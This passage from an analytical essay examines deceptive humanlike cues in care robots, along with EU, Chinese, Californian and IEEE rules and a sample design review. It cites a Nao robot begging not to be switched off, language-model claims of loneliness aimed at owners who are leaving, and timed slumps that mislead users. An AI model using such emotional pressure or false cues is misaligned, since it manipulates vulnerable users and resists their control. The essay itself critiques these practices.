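The evidence on adults is less direct. In *Changing human's impression of empathy from agent by verbalizing agent's position* (Tsumura and Yamada, 2024), a robotic agent told people about its opinions, hobbies, work, money, personality or body before a joint task. The topic affected people's empathy with the agent but not their trust in it. The students who heard a robot state facts about its hardware trusted it less than those who heard it confess to loneliness, but their reported disclosure did not differ significantly. Neither experiment isolates the effect of saying "I am just a robot".

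The sentence will probably do little for adults' privacy and might do harm. Most adults already know that they are talking to a machine, and some people in earlier experiments gave this as a reason for being open with it, so a reminder might encourage them to say more. They often don't know who will receive their words, so a better sentence would be "I'm a machine, and your daughter can read what you tell me."

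Babel and colleagues say that research casts doubt on whether a robot that keeps admitting it is a machine can work as a tutor or companion. But a robot that pretends to have a human life can also put users off. In the pipe-sorting study by Pineda and colleagues, one participant ignored the robot arm's questions about hobbies and favourite colours because they seemed "very disingenuous". Another seemed more interested in the robot's own attributes than in its supposed experiences, so a robot can also make conversation by sharing true facts about itself.

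### Try the cue on the people who will live with it

Most of the experiments on these cues tested students or online volunteers for less than an hour. A company that sells a robot to people in their eighties needs to test it with people of that age, for weeks. Akbulut and colleagues point out that questionnaires and interviews can miss overreliance that users haven't noticed in themselves, and recommend observing behaviour in situations close to real decisions. For a care robot, researchers could record whether people fetch the charger when the battery is full, or undress in front of a camera they think is off.

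Small trials can miss serious problems. If nobody in a trial of 20 people misunderstands a cue, the true rate of misunderstanding could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance that all 20 would understand it (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). With 60 people and no misunderstandings, the upper limit falls to about 5%.

Long trials are expensive, and some people with dementia can't give informed consent. A trial might also cause the harm it is meant to detect, if a resident grows fond of a prototype and the company then takes it away.

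### Four levels of anthropomorphic deception

At a workshop in April 2026, Babel and colleagues presented a framework to help designers decide how humanlike a system should be. It sorts systems by their claims to humanlikeness, agency and selfhood. Humanlikeness means having features that resemble a person's, such as a face or voice. Agency means acting independently toward a goal, and selfhood means having a lasting identity with emotions or beliefs of its own.

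| Level | What the system claims | Example | When Babel and colleagues would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: None | Nothing humanlike | A silent robot vacuum cleaner | No special justification needed |
| 1: Transparent | Humanlike features, with reminders that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot" | As the standard for most uses |
| 2: Implicit | Humanlike features and agency, without correction | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | For a strong reason, such as better learning or health |
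| 3: Explicit | Emotions, beliefs or a lasting self | A chatbot that says it loves its users | In rare life-or-death cases |

They would require explicit consent at every level, and a clause in a user agreement would not be enough. The system would talk with the user or guardian about who is involved, what methods it may use and what could go wrong.

The framework is useful because designers can apply it to a single sentence of a robot's speech. A vacuum cleaner is at Level 0 until someone programs it to say "I love to vacuum!", which attributes humanlikeness, agency and selfhood to it. A team that had to justify that sentence might well leave it out.

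It works less well for bodily cues. A plush robot that breathes seems alive, but mice breathe too, so breathing isn't obviously a claim to humanlikeness, agency or selfhood. Babel and colleagues argue that even a speechless robot claims humanlikeness if its movements express goals or emotions, because it is communicating in ways people understand. But being understood by people doesn't make a robot humanlike any more than it makes a whimpering dog humanlike.

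The levels also don't depend on whether a cue is accurate. A slump that signals a low battery would get the same level as a slump on a timer, which misleads people. A robot could remind everyone that it is only a machine, look away while its camera recorded them, and still be at Level 1. The framework therefore needs a separate check for whether a robot conceals its abilities, which Danaher considers the worse kind of deception.

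Babel and colleagues may also overestimate what a correction can do. They say the vacuum cleaner could return to Level 1 by saying once that it can't really love things. The lower level would describe what the machine has said, but it wouldn't show that anyone's beliefs or feelings had changed. The children who learned about Nao's limits felt no less close to it.

The exceptions that Babel and colleagues allow at Level 3 are hard to reconcile with their demand for consent. One example is a robot that tells a suicidal person "I will miss you if you die". A person in that state can't sit through a discussion of the system's methods, and if they agreed to it months earlier, they may remember that the sentence is false. Babel and colleagues call the framework a preliminary draft and acknowledge that it assumes well-intentioned designers and needs empirical work.

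### What does EU law require?

The EU's AI Act covers manipulation in Article 5 and transparency in Article 50. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation.

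Article 5's condition of significant harm excludes most simulated cues from the ban. A resident who fetches a charger for a robot that only looks tired loses a few minutes. A robot pet that whimpered until a confused owner had spent their savings would be much closer to a violation. A robot that says it is sad breaks Article 5 only if the display also distorts a decision and causes significant harm, although Babel and colleagues suggest that systems claiming emotions may already fall under the ban.

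Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a simplifying law that came into force a few days earlier, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

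Under Article 50(1), the company that provides an interactive AI system must design it so that people learn they are interacting with AI. The Commission's non-binding guidelines say this requirement is meant partly to prevent overreliance and help people calibrate their trust. They list humanoid robots and "robotic companion pets" among the systems covered, and count physical actions as a form of interaction.

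A care robot that talks using a language model clearly falls under this duty, whether or not it slumps or simulates breathing. A plush toy whose motor moves at a fixed rate does not, because it isn't an AI system. A sleep companion that adapts to its user's breathing is harder to classify because its status depends on how its software works.

The Act makes an exception when the interaction with AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". A metal robot on wheels might qualify, but under the guidelines, providers should consider children, older people and people with disabilities if they are likely to encounter the system. Providers can't rely only on terms and conditions, a vague word such as "assistant" or a distinctive tone to tell people they are interacting with AI. For voice systems, the guidelines suggest a spoken statement at the start, with reminders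 during long interactions where appropriate.

The notice required by Article 50(1) must disclose that the robot is an AI, but it need not explain each cue the robot displays. A robot could give this notice and then slump on a timer without breaching Article 50(1). However, the guidelines state that meeting the transparency duties doesn't make a system lawful in other respects, so the ban on manipulation still applies.

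If a robot reads people's emotions to choose its own expression, Article 50(3) would require a care home using it to tell the people exposed to the system. Someone who uses such a robot privately at home is not a "deployer" under the Act and has no such duty. The Act also restricts emotion recognition in workplaces, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A care home could therefore breach the Act if its robot read carers' faces as well as residents'.

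Companies that breach Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. The duties apply to robots that were already on the market. They can also apply to trials, because the Act's research exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A company that tries out an AI robot in residents' homes may therefore have to give the notice.

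### China's rules on emotional interaction

China's rules deal with emotional dependence more directly. Its Interim Measures on humanlike AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services offered to the public that imitate a person's personality, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants, education and research if these involve no such interaction.

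Providers may not cater to users so excessively that they cause emotional dependence and damage real relationships. They may not manipulate users' emotions to lead them into unreasonable decisions against their interests, or generate content that draws out private information. They also may not make it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or cause addiction.

Several duties would affect a care robot's everyday behaviour. The provider must tell users that they are dealing with AI and warn older users prominently about risks. It must let users delete their conversations, and generally may not share them with third parties without consent. It must also give a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' summary seems to limit this duty to users who show signs of dependence, but the full text, as translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*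 (2026), applies it to all users.

When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct them by continuing the interaction. A companion robot that begged its owner not to switch it off, as Nao did, would probably break this rule. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent rule that applies whether or not harm results.

The Measures are less clear about which robots they cover. They list text, images, audio and video, but the list is open-ended and doesn't exclude a physical body. *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (Economic Information Daily, 2026) reports that the Measures encourage companionship services for older people. They therefore probably cover a talking companion robot. They would not cover a robot that only breathes or slumps, because it doesn't imitate a person's personality or thinking. A furry robot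 pet with moods may fall outside them for the same reason, although the EU's guidelines name such pets.

Chinese lawyers see the Measures as one part of a larger system. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) discuss them alongside a 2026 system of standards for humanoid robots that addresses physical safety and responsibility. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the Measures for not defining key concepts and the regulated parties clearly enough. For a robot, the responsible provider could be the manufacturer, the company that runs the language model or both.

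The fines are small by European standards. Where no other law sets a penalty, refusing to correct a violation can bring a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if it harms people's lives or health. For a large company, an order to stop the service would be much more serious.

### Does California's companion chatbot law reach robots?

California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it defines a companion chatbot, which need not have a screen, as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over repeated interactions.

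The law exempts some voice-controlled speakers, but only if they don't sustain a relationship or produce output likely to cause an emotional response. This implies that a physical device can count as a companion chatbot. A care robot that chats every day and remembers earlier conversations would probably fall under the law, but a toy that simulates breathing and doesn't talk would not.

Even when the law covers a robot, it has little effect on the robot's bodily cues. The operator must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, but people would rarely make that mistake with a robot in the room. The law's other main duties include having a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and reminding known minors at least every three hours that they are talking to AI and should take a break. Neither prevents a robot from seeming tired. A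 user injured by a violation can sue.

### Two IEEE standards

The engineering association IEEE has published two relevant standards. Companies can choose whether to follow them unless a contract or regulator requires it.

IEEE 7001 sets out testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, with separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal cases. It covers a care robot that decides where to go and what to do, but not a toy with a motor on a fixed cycle, because the toy makes no decisions to explain.

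One of the levels for users calls for a way to ask the system why it has just done something. Such a question would be a good test of a simulated cue. A robot that slumped at low charge could answer "My battery is at 12%." If a timer caused the slump, an honest answer would be "Thirty minutes have passed", and a designer embarrassed by that answer would have a reason to remove the cue.

IEEE 7014, a standard on emulated empathy, sets out ethical practices for designing and using systems that recognise, respond to or simulate emotions and other mental states. A robot with a worried face is clearly within its scope, and one that acts exhausted probably is too. Steady breathing might count if the designer meant it to express calm, but probably not if it only shows that the robot is on.

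### A design review of a home care robot

Suppose a company plans to sell a care robot in the EU to people in their eighties who live alone, some with early dementia. The robot carries trays, gives medication reminders and chats using a language model. Its chest rises and falls 14 times a minute. It slumps after every half hour of work to seem more lifelike. It turns its head toward voices to make eye contact, while a wide-angle camera in its chest watches for falls and sends video to a relative's app.

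The breathing could mislead someone in an emergency. If the fall detector crashed and the chest kept moving, the owner would think the robot was still monitoring them for falls. The company could make the chest move only while the detector and the phone connection were working. It should keep the rate constant, so that faster breathing doesn't alarm anyone. Since an owner may not notice that the breathing has stopped, the robot should also announce the fault and alert the relative.

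Linking the slump to the battery would make it accurate, but the company should still drop it, because an 85-year-old owner might respond by trying to prop the robot up or carry its tray. If the robot can get to its charger by itself, as Sony's aibo does, it doesn't need help, and a battery symbol with a spoken "I'm going to charge" would tell the owner enough.

The eye contact needs more work. The robot faces a voice even if it hasn't found a face, so the owner can't tell whether it has seen them. The company could have the head turn only toward a face that the camera has detected. The chest camera could still see people when the head is turned away, so it needs a visible light and a shutter that the owner can close by hand.

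With the shutter closed, the camera couldn't detect falls in the bathroom, where the owner may most want privacy. A pressure-sensitive mat could detect some falls there without taking pictures. Akbulut and colleagues cite evidence that humanlike robots in healthcare can make people ashamed and reluctant to share important information, so the robot should also turn its face away while its owner washes. It should do this only when the shutter is closed, because otherwise the gesture would falsely signal privacy, as critics of dishonest anthropomorphism describe.

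A single sentence from the language model could undo this work, so the company should run many test conversations and search them for the kinds of claims that Akbulut and colleagues list, such as "I feel lonely when you're not around". The tests should include moments when an owner says goodbye, refuses medicine or asks to cancel the service, because a claim of distress would put the most pressure on the owner then.

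At first use, the robot could say, "I'm a machine, not a person. My camera watches for falls, and your daughter can see the video." An owner with memory loss will need to hear this again. Visitors need to hear it too, because the EU duty to inform covers everyone who interacts with the robot, including a nurse who comes once a week.

The company should then test the revised robot for several weeks with at least 60 people like its customers. Some should have a version that doesn't breathe and uses a lamp to show that the fall detector is working. Researchers could arrange faults, with another safeguard in place, and count how many people in each group notice that the detector is off. They should also watch for anyone who thinks the robot has died when its chest stops moving. If that happens, the company should sell the lamp version to people with dementia, even if they prefer the breathing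 one.
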